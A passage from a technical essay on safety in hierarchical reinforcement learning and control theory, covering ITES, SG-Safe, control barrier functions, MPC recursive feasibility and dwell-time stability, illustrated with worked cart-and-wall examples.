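Zhang and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, limiting the upper level to subgoals within $k$ steps doesn't rule out good plans. If the best subgoal is 100 steps away and $k$ is 20, some subgoal within 20 steps makes the lower level take the same next 20 actions as the distant one would. The proof assumes that an action always has the same outcome in a given state, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the lower level already takes the quickest route to every subgoal. The second assumption fails whenever the agent can do something irreversible, and the third fails early in training.

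HRAC also has to learn the distances. It keeps a table of which pairs of explored states the agent has travelled between in $k$ steps or fewer. Because the lower level changes during training, the table combines the experience of many policies, which gives a better estimate of the quickest route than any single policy would. A neural network then learns to place states on a map so that two states are close together if they are within $k$ steps of each other. Unlike the table, the network can generalise to new states. For continuous spaces, the designer has to divide the space into cells to build the table.

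HRAC penalizes distant subgoals in training but doesn't forbid them. Its distance measure also counts only steps, not harm. Suppose the direct route through the oil spill takes 12 steps and the way round takes 25. If $k$ is 20, the dry spot beyond the spill counts as close, but the robot can't get there safely within 20 steps.

### How ITES adds safety at both levels

ITES (short for "Imagine To Ensure Safety"), the method in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, builds on HRAC by adding safety terms to the training of each level. In slightly simplified notation, the upper level learns to minimise

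$$L^{h}=-Q^{h}(s,g)+\beta_{\text{adj}}\,L_{\text{adj}}(s,g)-\beta^{h}_{\text{safe}}\,p_{\text{safe}}(g)+\lambda\,Q^{h}_{c}(s,g).$$

Here $Q^{h}$ is the total reward the agent expects if it sets subgoal $g$ in state $s$, and $L_{\text{adj}}$ is HRAC's penalty for distant subgoals. The other two terms concern safety.

The cost model, $p_{\text{safe}}(g)$, predicts the probability that the subgoal $g$ is safe. It learns from states the agent has visited, in batches balanced between safe and unsafe states so that the more common kind doesn't dominate. Predicting a probability gives the upper level a reason to choose points well inside the safe area, where the model is more certain, whereas a yes-or-no prediction would treat all safe points alike.

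The final term deals with subgoals that are safe in themselves but lead to harm later. $Q^{h}_{c}$ estimates the cost from now until the end of the episode if the agent sets a given subgoal. As in the Lagrangian method, the multiplier $\lambda$ is adjusted during training to keep this estimate within the limit $d$. ITES's developers added this term after finding that the cost model alone was not enough.

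The lower level needs its own safety term because it can do harm on the way to a safe subgoal, for instance by going too fast. ITES trains it using a world model, which predicts the results of actions. Starting from a real state, the algorithm imagines the lower level acting for $n$ steps, where $n$ is a random number from 1 to $k-1$. The cost model then gives the probability that the resulting state, $\hat{s}_n$, is safe:

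$$L^{l}=-Q^{l}(s,a,g)-\beta^{l}_{\text{safe}}\,p_{\text{safe}}(\hat{s}_n)$$

In the long run, checking one random step of the imagined path gives the path's average safety, with less computation than checking every step. The developers found that the more obvious method, checking every imagined state and adding up the penalties, made training less stable and the agent less safe. They blame the gradients, the signals that adjust the network during training, which grew out of control over 10 to 20 imagined steps, and the world model's errors, which built up.

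A path can have a high average safety score and still include an unsafe step. With $k$ at 20, there are 19 imagined steps to choose from. Suppose one path is certainly safe at 18 of them and certainly unsafe at one, so its average is 18/19, or about 0.95. Another path has a 90% chance of being safe at each step, so its average is 0.90. Training favours the first path. This is correct if the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps, since the first path has one and the second has 1.9 on average, but wrong if every step must be safe.

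ITES also uses the imagined paths only during training. When it acts, the lower level picks an action and carries it out without a final check that could block it.

### Is the budget really a budget?

ITES's cost limit is less strict than it looks, because ITES compares the cost still to come with the full limit $d$ at every subgoal. The delivery robot in the earlier running-total example instead compared that cost with what was left of its limit. Under ITES, an agent that has already used 20 units of a 25-unit limit can still plan to use another 25 without raising the multiplier.

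The limit would still hold on average if the multiplier depended only on the cost estimated at the start of each episode. But if the algorithm averages over states from whole episodes, as training from a replay buffer normally does, many of those states come near the end, when little cost remains. If the cost builds up evenly, the average cost still to come is about half the total, so the algorithm would treat a total of 50 as about 25.

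The average cost stayed below the limit in all three of the main tests. When the estimated cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls towards zero. In one test, the cost was only about half the limit, so the multiplier probably had little effect by the end of training. The fixed safety weights, $\beta^{h}_{\text{safe}}$ and $\beta^{l}_{\text{safe}}$, were probably the main reason the cost stayed below the limit. The developers chose these weights by trial and error, using 800 and 6 for the main tests and 10 and 0.001 for a set of easier ones. ITES therefore still depends on the kind of hand-tuning that a CMDP should make unnecessary.

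### What ITES achieved

Two of the main tests put a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, one C-shaped and one W-shaped, where each step within a set distance of a wall costs 1. In the third, a robot arm pushes an object to a target, and each step the object spends in a hazardous area costs 1. ITES's developers compared it with six single-level methods. Each entry below gives the success rate, then the average cost.

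| Method | C-shaped maze (limit 25) | W-shaped maze (limit 200) | Pusher (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 88%, 15.2 ± 17.3 | 35%, 183 ± 16.5 | 42%, 12.8 ± 0.9 |
| TD3-Lagrangian with a curriculum | 38%, 83.6 | 5%, 154 | not listed |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20%, 41.2 | 0%, 105 | 0%, 51.3 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 13%, 133.5 | 0%, 128.7 | 5%, 54.7 |
| FOCOPS | 0%, 19.4 | 0%, 141 | 0%, 55.8 |
| SafeDreamer | 0%, 13 | 0%, 216.3 | 0%, 6.7 |
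| CUP | 0%, 6.8 | 0%, 103.5 | 1%, 46.1 |

In the C-shaped maze, CUP and SafeDreamer had lower average costs than ITES, with CUP's the lowest, and FOCOPS was also within the limit. None of the three ever reached the goal. The developers explain that these agents kept their costs low mainly by standing still. The reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal, but the route around the walls leads away from the goal at first, so an agent that pursues immediate reward gets stuck. An agent stuck in a safe spot incurs no cost.

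The single-level methods did much better when the goal was nearer. In a simpler Safety Gym test, where good policies reach the goal in 100 to 200 steps, FOCOPS earned a reward of 15.0 with a safety cost of 33.7, and ITES earned 19.6 with a safety cost of 32.8. The cost limit was 40. But when the same task rewarded only reaching the goal, the agent trained with CUP again stood still.

Most of ITES's success in the C-shaped maze comes from using subgoals. HRAC, which has no safety terms, also succeeded about 90% of the time, as did a version of HRAC with a Lagrange multiplier at the upper level. The safety terms in ITES lowered cost by 42%. On the pusher task, ITES also succeeded more often than HRAC.

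### Did every run meet the limit?

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* claims that ITES consistently met the budget "across seeds" (separate training runs with different random numbers). Its figures for the C-shaped maze contradict this. The average cost over five runs was 15.2, with a reported spread of 17.3, against a limit of 25. Cost can't be negative, so if all five runs had stayed within the limit, the most spread-out results possible would be 25, 25, 25, 1 and 0, which have a standard deviation of about 13.4. The reported 17.3 is larger, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit if that figure is a standard deviation across runs, or at least one episode if it describes single episodes.

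The table supports the narrower claim in the abstract of the journal version of *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, that average costs per episode stayed below the budgets. The pusher results are the most convincing of the three, with an average cost of 12.8 and very little spread.

The limit in the W-shaped maze is generous, since it lets the robot spend 200 steps too close to a wall, or 40% of a full 500-step episode. ITES nearly reached this limit and still failed in 65% of episodes.

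These tests are all short. With a new subgoal every 20 steps, a maze episode has at most 25 subgoals, and a 100-step pusher episode has at most five. The developers call the tasks long-horizon partly because the robots have many joints to control. A warehouse robot might set hundreds of subgoals in a shift, so small errors would have far more chances to add up.

Training also involves a lot of unsafe behaviour. ITES starts with 30,000 random steps, after which its cost model detects only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze. It takes about 500,000 steps to become competent. Unsafe behaviour does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot would need other protection until then.

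### Removing safety from one level

ITES was also trained in the C-shaped maze with safety terms at only one level. Safety terms at the upper level reduced cost substantially. Adding them at the lower level reduced cost further and made the results more consistent, because an agent without the lower-level terms sometimes broke the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal.

They then removed the upper level and trained a single policy with imagined safety checks on one Safety Gym task. This policy was much less safe than ITES. The world model was reliable for only about 10 steps, so the agent couldn't learn to avoid anything further ahead. ITES used the same short predictions, but its subgoals were also 10 steps apart, so the predictions covered the steps to each subgoal. The developers give these results as training curves from five runs, so it is hard to say how much each part contributes.

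### Using subgoals only to explore

Another approach uses subgoals only during training. In *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024) train a subgoal policy alongside a safe policy that has a cost limit and a multiplier. The subgoals help the safe policy discover how to reach distant goals. In this study too, an agent trained with a rival method stayed in place.

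An agent that avoids every risk explores very little, so it may never find the safe route to a distant goal. Subgoals lead it there in stages. Because the finished agent has only one level, no upper level can give it a bad target. However, nobody can inspect its subgoals before it acts, and a change in the goal or the map may require a route it never learned.

Gorbov and colleagues continue this work with a method called SG-Safe. They tested it in Safety Gym and in POLAMP, a driving simulation.

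| Test | Method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | SG-Safe | 87% | 3% |
| Safety Gym | Best single-policy rival | 40% | 5% |
| POLAMP | SG-Safe | 90% | 3% |
| POLAMP | Lyapunov-RRT, a planner with a full map | 34% | 51% |

In Safety Gym, SG-Safe and the rival method had similar collision rates, but the rival reached the goal less than half as often. SG-Safe had about 3.4 collisions per 100 successful trips, compared with 12.5 for the rival. This measure does not reward a method for avoiding collisions by standing still. SG-Safe also needs no planning time when it acts, while the planner took roughly 10 to 30 seconds per episode.

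A 3% collision rate may be acceptable when the collisions are with boxes in a simulator, but it is far too high for a vehicle near people. SG-Safe limits a running sum of costs, so a policy can stay within the limit and still collide.

### Planning over learned distances and costs

A designer can have the upper level search a graph for subgoals instead of training it to name them. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) is an early example. An agent first learns to travel between states and to estimate how far apart they are. It then treats states from its replay buffer as points on a graph, finds the shortest path to the goal, and heads for the first point on that path. Every subgoal is a state the agent has visited, so none can be inside a wall.

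The graph depends on accurate distance estimates. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checked whether learned distances obey the triangle inequality, which says that going straight from A to C can't take longer than going by way of B. For groups of three states close together, violations averaged between 0.002 and 3.1 steps, depending on the learning method. For groups of three in general, they averaged 575 to 588 steps. An agent can therefore trust its estimates for short journeys much more than for long ones. This supports HRAC's preference for nearby subgoals and is a reason to build long routes from short connections.

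Neither of these methods includes a cost. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds one in two stages. The agent first learns to reach nearby goals with no constraint, then trains further with a cost limit to become safer. It also learns to predict the cost of travelling between two states. The planner can then build a graph with a distance and a cost for each connection and, as the workshop version describes, remove the unsafe connections.

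Removing unsafe connections doesn't limit the cost of the whole path, because the small costs of the remaining connections can still add up. CoSHRL avoids this by checking the whole path. It is also hard to set a single limit for the lower level, since one that suits a short, clear path may be far too strict for a longer path through hazards.

Feng's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2025), also combines planning with a safe lower level. The combination reduced risk by up to 74.2% in two-dimensional navigation and up to 49.3% in navigation by camera, with success rates as good or better.

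The thesis also proposes a reason why constrained learning so often breaks its limits. Each update seeks as much reward as the limit allows, which pushes the policy to the boundary. The algorithm can only estimate the cost from a sample of runs, so a small error can then take the policy over the limit. Feng's algorithm becomes more cautious when a violation looks likely and returns to seeking reward when there is room below the limit. It reduced violations by up to 99% compared with earlier methods. A lower level trained this way should cause fewer unexpected violations, though the planner still has to add up the costs along the route.

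### More reliable subgoals without a cost limit

Several methods, including HRAC and *Strict Subgoal Execution*, help the agent reach its subgoals but don't measure harm. *Strict Subgoal Execution* plans over a graph and uses records of failures and partial successes to separate the subgoals the lower level can reach from those it can't. A separate policy explores parts of the space that the agent has seldom visited. When the lower level fails along a connection in the graph, the method raises that connection's penalty, which reflects only difficulty. If a robot often fails to get through a narrow doorway, the planner becomes more likely to choose another route, but it wouldn't avoid an oil spill that the robot always crosses successfully.

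*S3*, by Srivastava and Jerath, distinguishes between subgoals that the lower level can reach and those it reaches consistently. If a robot gets through a doorway on some attempts and gets stuck on others, but nearly always reaches a junction in the corridor, S3 steers the upper level towards the junction.

To do this, it trains a network to predict where the agent will be at the end of the interval, given its state and subgoal. The prediction is a mixture of several possible outcomes. If the robot ends up 3 metres past the doorway half the time and 3 metres short of it the other half, a network that predicted only the average would place it in the doorway, where it never stops. The mixture keeps both outcomes, and their variance of 9 shows how uncertain the result is. S3 uses the total variance to define a potential,

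$$\Phi(s_t,g_t)=-\beta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t+c}\mid s_t,g_t),$$

where $c$ is the number of steps between subgoals and $\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}$ adds up the variances of all the parts of the state. At each new subgoal, the upper level receives the ordinary reward plus $\gamma\Phi_{\text{new}}-\Phi_{\text{old}}$.

Ignoring discounting, the potentials in this form of reward cancel over an episode, except for the first and last, because each is added once and subtracted once. The extra reward therefore guides training without changing which policy is best. This is an advantage if the original reward is right, but it also means that S3, unlike a constraint, can't make the agent give up any reward for the sake of safety.

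The gain was largest in Ant Fall, a task where a four-legged robot must push a block into a gap and walk across it. S3 succeeded in 37.4% of episodes, compared with 5.9% for HIRO, an earlier method that relabels failures, and none for HRAC. HRAC's proof doesn't cover this task, because the robot can't undo a misplaced block.

In Ant Push, where a bad push can permanently block the way to the goal, S3 succeeded in 18.6% of episodes and HRAC in 18.0%, with large uncertainty in both figures. They were also about equal in a plain maze, at 82.7% and 83.2%. S3 therefore seems most useful when small differences in how the agent carries out a subgoal have lasting effects. All of these figures come from five runs per method.

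Srivastava and Jerath also varied the interval between subgoals in the maze, trying 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. The agent finished fastest with 10, and training became unstable at 50 and above. Longer intervals gave the lower level more time to drift, so the upper level could no longer predict the result.

During training in Ant Push, the robot's predicted end points moved away from the area where a push would block the goal. This hazard also prevents success, so the ordinary reward already discourages it. S3 would not necessarily prevent a harm that doesn't affect the task. If a robot scratches the same door every time it goes through, the outcome is predictable, so S3 does not discourage it. Since S3 and ITES both build on HRAC, a designer could try adding S3's reward to ITES, whose cost terms would count the scratches.

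## Making each subgoal end where the next can safely begin

A cart starts from rest on a straight track with a wall at the 10 m mark. Its subgoal is to reach the 8 m mark as quickly as possible, and its brakes can decelerate it at up to 2 m/s². It arrives at 4 m/s. Stopping from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, which here is 16/4 = 4 m. Only 2 m of track remain, so the cart can no longer avoid the wall, even though it reached its subgoal without a collision.

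The subgoal should have specified a maximum speed for the cart as well as a position. To stop within 2 m, the cart can pass the 8 m mark at no more than √(2 × 2 × 2) = 2.83 m/s. A check of position alone, which is what ITES's cost model would do if the subgoal left out speed, gives the same result for both arrivals.

### Working backwards from the wall

The handover state, in which one subgoal ends and the next begins, therefore has to include everything that affects what the cart can do next, which here is its position $s$ and speed $v$. The state is recoverable if the cart can still stop in time, that is, if $s+v^2/4\le 10$.

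| Position | Highest recoverable speed |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 6.32 m/s |
| 4 m | 4.90 m/s |
| 6 m | 4.00 m/s |
| 8 m | 2.83 m/s |
| 9 m | 2.00 m/s |
| 10 m | 0 m/s |

A cart moving at 4 m/s has to start braking at the 6 m mark. If it holds that speed until the subgoal ends at 8 m, it will already be 2 m past that point.

The next subgoal can set a stricter limit than the wall does. If the cart must enter a dock at the 9 m mark at no more than 1 m/s, it must pass the 8 m mark at no more than √(1² + 2 × 2 × 1) = 2.24 m/s. At 2.5 m/s it could avoid the wall but would enter the dock too fast. The designer should start from the last subgoal, find the states from which the agent can complete it, and require the previous subgoal to end in one of them. The delivery robot's 6 units of charge at the end of leg two came from working backward in the same way.

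*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, counts permanently losing the ability to recover as a safety failure in its own right. By that standard, the cart fails at the 6 m mark, before it hits anything.

Cruise control has the same problem. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes a controller that treats any gap above a minimum as safe, and points out that the car may still be closing too fast to slow down before the gap becomes too small. A car that is closing at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² loses another 10 m before it matches the speed of the car in front. The remedy is to subtract that distance from the gap in advance. *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) repeats the stopping-distance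 calculation for systems that respond less directly, such as a cart whose brakes take time to build up force.

Control engineers call a set of states control-invariant if some controller can keep the system inside it forever. The cart's recoverable states form such a set. Finding such a set is hard for most machines. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard method for general systems typically can't handle more than four state variables. The cart has two, but an arm with six joints has twelve, because each joint has a position and a speed.

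### Why a safe plan now implies one at the next step

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. If the plan is too short, the controller can fail as the cart did. Suppose it plans 1 second ahead and the cart is at the 4 m mark, moving at 4 m/s. Coasting takes the cart to the 8 m mark, which breaks no constraint. From there, even full braking would carry it to 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 m, so the controller has no acceptable plan.

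The usual solution is a terminal set, a set of states in which every plan must end. The set has to be control-invariant, and all its states have to satisfy the constraints. This gives recursive feasibility, which means that if the controller can find an acceptable plan at the start, it can find one at every later step. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025), on controlling quadrotor drones, uses the standard proof:

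1. The current plan has actions $u_0,u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$ and ends in a state $x_N$ in the terminal set.
2. The agent carries out $u_0$. The remaining actions $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$ still lead to $x_N$ and still satisfy every constraint.
3. Because the terminal set is control-invariant, some further action keeps the agent inside it. Adding that action to the end gives a complete new plan of $N$ steps.
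4. The same argument applies at the next step, and at every step after that.

The controller is free to choose a better plan than this one, but it always has this one available.

A simple terminal set for the cart is "standing still, short of the wall". It is easy to compute but restrictive. With 1-second plans, the cart could never go faster than 2 m/s, even 100 m from the wall, because each plan must end with the cart stopped. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) warns that requiring plans to end at rest can drastically reduce the range of states from which the controller works. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) relaxes the requirement by letting a plan end in any state from which a known controller can reach a safe set within a fixed extra time. Two extra seconds of braking would let the cart travel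 at up to 6 m/s.

When no plan ends inside the terminal set, engineers can turn the set into a preference, so that the controller accepts plans ending outside it but penalizes them heavily. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that this gives up the guarantee, though it can restore a plan for a while, in the hope that a later plan will satisfy the constraint again. The paper also warns that the sets engineers can compute in practice may not be control-invariant, in which case step 3 of the proof fails.

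### What model error does to the proof

Step 2 assumes that the agent ends up exactly where the plan predicted. If it doesn't, the remaining actions start from the wrong state and may end outside the terminal set.

For example, every plan might be correct according to a model in which the brakes slow the cart by 2 m/s², but worn brakes might slow it by only 1.8 m/s². If the cart passes the 8 m mark at 2.83 m/s, it then needs 2.22 m to stop and hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

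The designer can allow for this by planning for the weakest brakes the cart might have. If those brakes slow it at 1.8 m/s², the speed cap at the 8 m mark falls to √(2 × 1.8 × 2) = 2.68 m/s. Robust MPC generalises this approach. In *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022), the planner tightens each constraint by the distance a disturbance could push the system, and uses a terminal set that a controller can keep the system inside despite the worst disturbance. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) builds a similar margin around the planned path and uses it to supervise a controller that is still learning.

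These guarantees cover only disturbances within the assumed bounds. A larger bound covers more disturbances but makes the cart slower, and if the bound is large enough, the controller may have no acceptable plan at the start.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function gives the agent a test that it can apply to each action without planning ahead. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. An action passes if

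$$\dot h(x,u)\ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action and $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. The agent can therefore approach the boundary quickly when it is far away, has to slow down as it gets closer, and can't cross.

The obvious choice for the cart is its distance from the wall, $10-s$. Chen and colleagues explain why this fails in the same kind of problem. The rate of change of the distance is $-v$, which braking doesn't affect immediately, so the test can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. And if the cart is at the wall and still moving, no action can save it. A function that works subtracts the stopping distance when the cart is moving towards the wall:

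$$h=10-s-\frac{v^2}{4}$$

If $u$ is the cart's acceleration, then $\dot h=-v(1+u/2)$. Full braking, $u=-2$, makes $\dot h$ zero, so it passes the test in every recoverable state. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the test becomes $u\le 2(h/v-1)$. The table shows the accelerations the test permits at 4 m/s.

| Position | $h$ | Highest acceleration permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 6 | +1 m/s² |
| 2 m | 4 | 0 m/s² (coast) |
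| 4 m | 2 | −1 m/s² |
| 6 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes how to add this test to an existing controller. At each moment, a filter replaces the controller's proposed action with the closest action that passes. The cart's lower level can therefore keep its instruction to go as fast as possible, and the filter will start slowing the cart well before the 8 m mark. Ames and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, any controller that uses only actions that pass the test keeps the system in the safe set.

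For machines more complicated than the cart, a formula for $h$ may be hard to find. Chen and colleagues start with a backup policy, such as "brake fully until you stop", and a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. They prove that the states from which the backup policy reaches this small set in a given time, without breaking a constraint on the way, form a control-invariant set. The agent can check whether it is in that larger set by simulating the backup policy. An upper level could apply the same check to the predicted end of a subgoal before setting that subgoal.

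A better backup policy gives the agent more freedom. If the cart's policy braked at only 1 m/s², the check would limit its speed to 2 m/s at the 8 m mark, instead of 2.83 m/s. Chen and colleagues found that in many practical problems, a good backup policy gave a set close to the largest possible one.

### Starting outside the safe set

A barrier function protects a subgoal only if the previous one ended inside the safe set. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) simulates an object heading for a wall at 25 m/s. The wall was at 1 m, and the object was supposed to stay beyond 3 m. The simulation used a standard barrier for systems controlled through acceleration and tested four starting positions. The object hit the wall when it started at 2 m or 5 m. Acceleration was unlimited, so weak brakes weren't the cause. At 5 m the object was in a permitted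 position, but its speed put it outside the set that the barrier protects.

Moon and colleagues added a second boundary at the wall itself. They rescaled the barrier so that $h$ is 0 at the 3 m mark and −1 at the wall, and then required

$$\ddot h+2\zeta\omega\,\dot h+\omega^2\,\frac{h}{h+1}\ge 0.$$

The last term acts like a spring that becomes infinitely stiff as the object nears the wall. The constants $\omega$ and $\zeta$ set how strongly and how smoothly it responds. With this constraint, the object avoided the wall from both positions where the standard barrier had failed.

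However, the method works only if the object can brake hard enough. Stopping from 25 m/s within 1 m takes an average deceleration of more than 300 m/s², about 32 times the acceleration of gravity. The cart in the opening example, which brakes at 2 m/s², would still hit the wall. For a machine with limited brakes, a second boundary has to be far enough from the first to leave room to stop.

### When each constraint is satisfiable but both are not

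Suppose other carts follow close behind, so the cart must also keep moving at 1 m/s or more. A barrier function for this rule is $v-1$, and with $\alpha(h)=h$ again, the cart may decelerate at no more than $v-1$ m/s².

At the 8.5 m mark and 2 m/s, the cart satisfies both constraints because it is above the minimum speed and needs only 1 m to stop. But the wall's barrier requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or more, while the minimum-speed barrier permits at most 1 m/s², so no action satisfies both barriers.

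*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls constraints compatible in a given state if a single action satisfies them all, and gives a test for constraints that are linear in the action. They conflict if adding them with some choice of positive weights cancels out the action and leaves a false inequality. Here the wall requires $-1.5-u\ge 0$ and the minimum speed requires $u+1\ge 0$. Adding them gives $-0.5\ge 0$, which is false, so the constraints conflict.

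At the 8 m mark and 2 m/s, both barriers permit braking at exactly 1 m/s², so the cart passes the test there but fails it moments later. No choice of $\alpha$ can fix this, because a cart that must keep moving towards a wall will eventually reach it. The designer has to change the plan, for instance by ending the minimum-speed rule at the 9 m mark. The cart can then switch to the next subgoal at any speed from 1 to 2 m/s and stop in time.

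Compatibility is generally hard to check, according to *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022), which aims to confirm or rule it out before the controller runs. In *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022), the designer instead works on one barrier at a time but assumes weaker actuators than the machine has. Under certain conditions, the spare force guarantees that the machine can satisfy all the barriers together, though this method is more cautious than any one constraint would need.

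### What to do when a subgoal fails

An agent needs something safe to do if it can't finish a subgoal. One option, which comes from the proof of recursive feasibility, is to continue with the old plan. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) applies this to cars. The car always stores a safe sequence of actions. If the planner finds a new safe sequence, the new one replaces the old. Otherwise, the car follows the rest of the old sequence and tries again at the next step.

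According to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, stopping isn't always safe for a robot that is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something. The survey concludes that no single response is safe for every robot, and that the right one may be to move to the state with the least risk in the current task. Each subgoal may therefore need its own fallback, which the agent has to keep available while it works.

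| Subgoal | Fallback | What the agent must keep available |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the 8 m mark | Brake to a stop | Enough track to stop |
| Carry a crate across an aisle | Set it down in a marked bay | An empty bay within reach |
| Drive one leg of the delivery route fast | Drive the other legs slowly | 3 units of charge for each remaining leg, plus the reserve |

A fallback can itself cause harm, so the designer should check it against the same constraints as the main plan. For example, if the nearest empty space for the crate is in front of a fire exit, setting the crate down there breaks a protected condition from an earlier subgoal.

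After a fallback, the agent is seldom in the state where the next subgoal was meant to start. The upper level must replan from the agent's actual state, using what remains of each cost limit. Simply repeating the failed subgoal may be unsafe because the first attempt has already used some of the charge.

### Two stable controllers that diverge together

Moving to the next subgoal often changes the lower level's controller as well as its target. Switching between two controllers can make the system unstable, even if each one would bring it back to its target on its own.

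In a standard example from switched systems theory, the state is two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the target is zero for both.

$$\text{Mode A:}\quad \dot x=-x+10y,\quad \dot y=-100x-y$$

$$\text{Mode B:}\quad \dot x=-x+100y,\quad \dot y=-10x-y$$

Under either mode alone, the state spirals in towards zero and loses about 18% of its size with each turn. Mode A's spiral is stretched along the $y$-axis and mode B's along the $x$-axis. An agent that switches modes each time the state crosses an axis can follow only the outward part of each spiral.

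| Time | Mode just used | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | none | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 s | B | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | A | 0 | −9.1 |
| 0.15 s | B | −27.2 | 0 |
| 0.20 s | A | 0 | 82.0 |

The state grows 82-fold in a fifth of a second.

One remedy is to make the agent stay in each mode for a minimum time, called the dwell time. Suppose each mode has a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the system is from its target, which shrinks at a rate of at least $\lambda$ while that mode runs. At a switch, the agent starts using the other mode's function, which may give a value up to $\mu$ times as large for the same state. After a time $\tau$ in one mode and a switch, the measure is at most $\mu e^{-\lambda\tau}$ times its earlier value. It is certain to shrink overall if this factor is below 1, which means that

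$$\tau>\frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}.$$

With $\mu=4$ and $\lambda=0.5$ per second, the dwell time is 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. If the agent switches every 2 seconds, the measure could grow by up to 47% each time. If it switches every 4 seconds, the measure falls by at least 46%.

For modes A and B, the functions $10x^2+y^2$ and $x^2+10y^2$ both shrink at a rate of 2 per second, and neither is ever more than ten times the other. The dwell time is therefore ln(10)/2, or about 1.15 seconds. The agent in the table switched more than 20 times as often. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so faster switching may also be stable. If both modes share one Lyapunov function, $\mu$ is 1 and the agent can switch at any rate.

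A dwell time can conflict with safety: a cart that must stay in its current mode for 2.8 seconds may need to brake sooner. The designer can let the agent switch to its fallback at any moment and then require it to stay there for the full dwell time. An early switch can enlarge the measure by a factor of up to 4, so this exception works only if emergencies are rare.

The formula also assumes that both modes steer towards the same target. If the subgoals have different targets, the old measure may be close to zero at the handover while the new one is large, so no fixed $\mu$ exists. Each subgoal must then end in a state from which the next controller converges to its own target, and the designer can treat those states as a terminal set.

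A system can keep its constraints without being stable, like the delivery robot that weaves from wall to wall. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (2024) extends a filter that checks an agent's actions in advance, so that it enforces a stability condition as well as the constraints.

### Changing the weights on objectives mid-run

Switching between weightings of the objectives causes a related problem, even though each weighting might have passed a safety test on its own. For example, an upper level might favour speed in open space and caution near obstacles.

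Al Ozaibi and colleagues explain why those tests don't cover the combination. A CMDP limits a policy's expected cost over the states that policy visits. The cart's cautious policy never approaches the wall at 4 m/s, so its low cost doesn't show what it would do there. If the cart drives with the fast weights and switches to the cautious ones at the 8 m mark, the cautious policy takes over in a state it would never have entered on its own. Accepting only weightings that are safe for a whole run would instead rule out the fast weights, even though they are harmless in open space.

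In this method, the upper level, called a meta-policy, chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each of four quantities: reaching goals, making progress, saving energy and avoiding collisions. The lower level acts on those weights for five steps, and then the upper level chooses again. The lower level has no information about the task or the collision limit and only maximises the weighted sum it receives.

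The upper level draws its weights at random, and training gives it a bonus for keeping a wide range of weights in use. In the ideal case, the probability of a set of weights $z$ in state $s$ is

$$\omega(z\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(J_\lambda(s,z)/\alpha\big),$$

where $J_\lambda$ is the expected task reward minus the Lagrangian charge for collisions, and $\alpha$ (here a number, not the function in the barrier test) is the strength of the bonus. In open space, most weightings have similar values of $J_\lambda$, so the upper level varies them freely. Near an obstacle, weightings that neglect collisions score much lower and become rare. With $\alpha=2$, a weighting that scores 2 points less than another is still about 37% as likely, while one that scores 20 points less is about 22,000 times less likely. Unsafe weights therefore become improbable, but nothing forbids them.

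Training has three stages, partly to avoid the instability of training two levels at once. The lower level first trains with random weights. The two levels then train together without the collision limit. Finally, the lower level stops training, and the upper level continues with the limit in force.

Their corridor experiment tested the damped multiplier and also examined how the weights change near obstacles. In the examples shown, the upper level prioritized avoiding collisions as the agent approached an obstacle and gave this less priority once the agent had passed. A strong bonus ($\alpha=2$) kept more variety in the weights than a weak one ($\alpha=0.2$) while the smoothed collision count stayed below the limit.

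This is thin evidence that changing weights mid-run is safe. The task was simple, and the examples of changing weights are illustrations, not a measured average. Al Ozaibi and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that how to define feasibility when weights change over time is still an open question. They also observed the upper level acting partly as a corrective controller, continually adjusting the weights to steer the agent instead of choosing a trade-off and keeping to it. A dwell time would rule out such constant adjustment, but the five-step interval doesn't come from a dwell-time calculation.

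### Leaving enough in the tank

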